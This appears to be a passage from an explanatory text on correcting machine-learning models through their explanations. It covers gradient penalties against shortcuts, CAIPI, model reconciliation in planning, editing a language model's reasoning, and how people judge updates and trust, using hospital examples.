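One way to make that translation is to train the network again with a penalty for using whatever a person has marked as irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Their loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is:

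*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual prediction loss. For each training example *n*, *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the correct class *k* and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the predicted probability. The second term is new. *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if a person has marked input *j* of that example as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to marked inputs. The third term discourages large parameters θᵢ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

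Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its sickest patients all had their X-rays taken on a portable scanner, which prints a tag in the corner of the image. In the training data, every X-ray with pneumonia has both a shadow on the lung and a tag, and every healthy one has neither. To keep the arithmetic short, let the shadow and the tag be single inputs, each 0 or 1:

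score = *w*_shadow · shadow + *w*_tag · tag − 2.5

The probability of pneumonia is *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−score). One classifier has weights of 1 for the shadow and 4 for the tag, and another has weights of 5 and 0:

| X-ray | Classifier that relies on the tag | Classifier that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow and tag | 92% | 92% |
| Neither | 8% | 8% |
| Shadow only | 18% | 92% |
| Tag only | 82% | 8% |

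The training data contain only the first two kinds of X-ray, so both classifiers have the same prediction loss. The loss therefore gives the hospital no reason to prefer the second classifier, although the first would miss pneumonia in anyone whose X-ray came from another scanner.

Now a radiologist marks the tag as irrelevant. With two classes, the gradient in the second term is *w*_tag(1 − 2*p*). For the first classifier, given an X-ray with both features, this is 4 × (1 − 1.85) = −3.4, which adds a penalty of about 11.5λ₁, while the second classifier has no penalty. Training therefore pushes the tag's weight towards zero, and the shadow's weight must rise to keep the predictions accurate.

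Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In training, the shade of the patch revealed the digit, but in the test it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the patches were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained on clean images.

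Marking images takes time, but people may not have to mark many. In a toy problem where two rules fitted the data equally well, marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the total, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other. Ross and colleagues also describe a method for cases where nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant. The software trains one network, then trains another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first relied on most. Repeating this lets an expert choose among several accurate networks that rely on different inputs.

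The penalty stops the network from using the tag but does not ensure that it uses a good basis for its predictions instead. It might turn to the posture of patients too ill to stand. The hospital would not discover this by testing on more of its own X-rays, because they would contain the same misleading patterns.

### Explanatory interactive learning

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turned corrections like these into a repeated exchange called explanatory interactive learning. The system picks a case, predicts the answer and shows an explanation. If the answer is wrong, the person corrects it. If the answer is right but the reason is wrong, the person marks the parts of the explanation that should not matter. The system then learns from the feedback and picks another case.

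Their method, CAIPI, needs no gradients, so it works with any kind of model. It makes copies of the case, changing the irrelevant part and keeping the answer. For the X-rays, it would add copies with the tag erased or replaced, still labelled as pneumonia. In a test on pictures of clothing with misleading corner patches, one altered copy of each training image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. These corrections came from a simulated person who never made a mistake.

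*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to a real scientific problem, detecting a disease in sugar beet leaves. The network was 99% accurate, which seemed too good for such a hard task. Heatmaps showed that it identified diseased samples mainly from the gel beneath the leaf. A biologist marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the network with a gradient penalty. Accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95%. When they replaced the background with a uniform value, the retrained network was 82% accurate and the old one 50%, which is no better than guessing.

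Correcting a model can therefore lower its measured accuracy if the test images contain the same shortcut. Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a network that recognised horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the image, much like the scanner tag. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%, but the test photos of horses had tags too, so the figures don't show how accurate either version would be on photos without tags.

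Explanations can also mislead at this step. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods and scored how strongly different explanations still pointed to the shortcut. On digits with corner patches, the gradient penalty cut the score from 23% to 0% when it was measured with gradients, the same quantity that training had penalised. With LIME, the score fell only from 60% to 32%. Yet accuracy had fully recovered, so the remaining LIME score may be due more to LIME than to the network. On ISIC19 medical images, most of the scores improved but accuracy did not. A test on cases without the shortcut is better evidence of a repair than any of these scores.

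Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) review the many later variants in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. Recent results are still mixed. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tried CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two on photos of men and women, using outlines of each person as simulated feedback. The corrections usually made the network focus more on the person and less on the background, but 20 of the 22 versions were less accurate than the original, by up to 12 percentage points. In most versions, the errors became slightly more balanced between men and women, but the original made only about 65 errors in the test, so a few photos could explain the change.

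*Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) shows that people can get a false impression of a system's quality when the system selects the cases they review. It suggests that people should select the cases instead, guided by a summary of the system's overall behaviour. Many systems select cases with uncertain predictions, but a scanner tag makes a classifier confident, so the radiologist might never see the X-rays that would reveal the problem. In the gender study, CAIPI improved the network's focus most when it used photos that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence.

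Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) note in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* that most research on correcting models through their explanations has studied algorithms rather than the people who are supposed to correct them. They asked 713 people to check boxes that an image classifier had supposedly drawn around blurred faces, and to move any box that was in the wrong place. In the first experiment, people's final boxes covered 80% of the face on average when the original box was right and 69% when it was wrong, so their feedback was less accurate when a correction was needed. The order in which people saw good and bad boxes made little difference. The study did not use a real classifier, so it could not test whether this feedback would improve one.

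### Model reconciliation

Sometimes a person objects to a good plan because they don't know a relevant fact. Planning software chooses actions using a model of what each action requires and costs, and the person judges the plan using their own model. Suppose the hospital's software decides to keep a patient in the emergency department for two hours and then move her to Ward B. The nurse thinks this is a mistake because she believes Ward A has a free bed now. The software's model includes three facts that hers lacks: surgeons have reserved the bed in Ward A, Ward B has a new monitor, and the porters change shifts at five. She needs only the first fact to see why the plan makes sense.

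Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues set out this approach in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). Let π be the plan, *H* the person's model, and *E* a set of changes that bring *H* closer to the system's model. The explanation is the smallest *E* for which:

cost of π in *H* + *E* = lowest cost of any plan in *H* + *E*

An explanation only has to change the person's model enough that the plan looks optimal to them, even if their model still differs from the system's. This keeps explanations short, but learning another true fact could make the plan look bad again. The researchers therefore also define a stricter kind of explanation that no remaining difference between the models can overturn. The software also has to estimate what the person believes, and if it estimates wrongly, it may tell them something they already know.

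The nurse's model may also be the correct one. If she knows that the surgeons cancelled the operation an hour ago, accepting the explanation would replace a true belief with a false one. The explanation is still useful because it shows her which entry in the software's model is out of date. If the interface lets her edit that model, she can correct the entry and have the software plan again.

### Editing a language model's reasoning

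A person can try to correct a language model's reasoning by rewriting it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson et al., 2025) describes a tool that lets developers go back to an earlier message between AI agents, edit it and run the agents again from that point. A similar interface could let a doctor delete a false step from a reasoning trace and have the model continue from there.

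Editing the trace may not remove the cause of a mistake, because how much the answer relies on the trace varies between tasks, as Lanham and colleagues found. The edit leaves the input unchanged, including the family doctor's letter in the earlier example, which swayed the model without appearing in its trace. If the hospital doctor deletes the step about lactate and runs the model again, the model may still recommend admission because of the letter and write a new justification.

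The result of an edit is also hard to interpret. If the answer stays the same, the trace may still be faithful, because the patient's age and heart disease might be enough for admission without the lactate reading. If the answer changes, the new text influenced the model, but the old text may not have caused the original answer. To find out whether the letter did, the doctor would have to remove the letter itself and compare several runs with it to several without it, because the model's answers can vary by chance.

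Even a successful edit corrects only one answer. The model's parameters stay the same, so it can make the same mistake about the next patient unless the developer retrains it or the hospital changes the model's standing instructions.

### Teaching an agent through instructions

Some newer systems let people without technical training change the policy itself. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) tested one with 34 people who taught an agent to drive in a racing game. Users give instructions such as "slow down before turns" and demonstrate with a game controller. A language model turns the instructions into a small program with named quantities, such as the desired speed, and the demonstrations determine the numbers in it. Users then watch the agent drive and read a short summary of its strategy.

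The summary gave some users the terms they needed to make a precise correction. One user read that the agent slowed down when a quantity called "border" indicated a sharp corner, and told the agent to accelerate whenever "border" was below 0.4. The language model added that condition to the program.

Half the participants used InterPReT and the other half trained an ordinary neural network by demonstration alone. Both groups' agents drove about equally fast on the practice track, but the InterPReT group used 44% less demonstration data. Their agents also did better on new tracks and when the researchers added random errors to the controls. The experiment did not isolate the summary's effect, because only the InterPReT group could give instructions.

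Users were also poor at judging how well their teaching had worked. On the practice track, the InterPReT group rated their agents more highly than the other group rated theirs. On new tracks the ratings did not differ significantly, even though the InterPReT group's agents performed better. Because the language model rewrites the program after each new instruction, a correction could also change behaviour that the user was happy with.

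### Checking whether an update helped

People tend to assume that their corrections have worked. *Assessing Policy Updates*, from October 2025, tested this with 280 people who corrected an agent's moves in a simple grid game. After each round, the software picked the new policy from a ready-made set that best matched the corrections so far. In the group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved performance on the board where people had given feedback, but only 65% improved average performance across 18 boards.

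The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original board again. Yet people thought the original board best showed the effect of their feedback.

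The admission rule shows why replaying the same case can mislead. Suppose a doctor complains that the adviser relied on a spoiled blood sample for the patient with all four facts, so the hospital deletes the part of the rule that uses lactate:

admit = age 65 or over AND heart disease

The new rule still admits that patient, so rerunning her case shows no problem. But three of the 16 possible patients, all with low blood pressure and raised lactate, would now be sent home instead of admitted. The hospital could find such patients by running both versions of the rule on last month's records and listing everyone whose recommendation changed.

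Doctors would then have to judge which version was right about each of those patients. The grid experiment avoided this difficulty because the researchers knew the true score of every policy and used those scores to choose the most revealing board. A hospital that knew the true value of both versions would not need the comparison.

### Trust after an error

People may stop relying on an adviser after it makes a mistake. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), Kox and colleagues tested ways to restore trust. People played a game with an artificial teammate that failed to warn them of an approaching enemy. Afterwards, the teammate gave an explanation, expressed regret, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the teammate expressed regret, and it recovered more when the teammate also gave an explanation.

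Explanations that expose bad reasons can reduce trust, even when the answers are right. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three versions of a learning session. The system gave the same answers in each version, and these were wrong at first but right by the end. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the correct rule, compared with 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and 12% when they never did. Schramowski and colleagues found a similar result in a study of 106 people. Correcting a system may also reduce trust. In a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, cited by Pesenti and colleagues, people who could give feedback trusted the model less and thought it less accurate.

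People who lose trust in a system because of a fault should regain it only if the fault has been fixed. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites Pareek and colleagues (2024), who found that just notifying people of an update can help restore trust after a failure. It also cites Zhang and colleagues, who showed that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. A notice can therefore restore trust even if the update didn't fix the fault.

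Suppose the hospital's adviser recommends admission because of a spoiled blood sample, then displays an apology and an accurate explanation of the mistake. If nobody changes the rule or the way the laboratory handles samples, the adviser will repeat the mistake, and a doctor whose trust has returned is less likely to catch it. To find out whether the system is repaired, the hospital would have to count wrong recommendations for patients with old samples before and after the change, because doctors' scores on a trust questionnaire could improve even if that number stayed the same.
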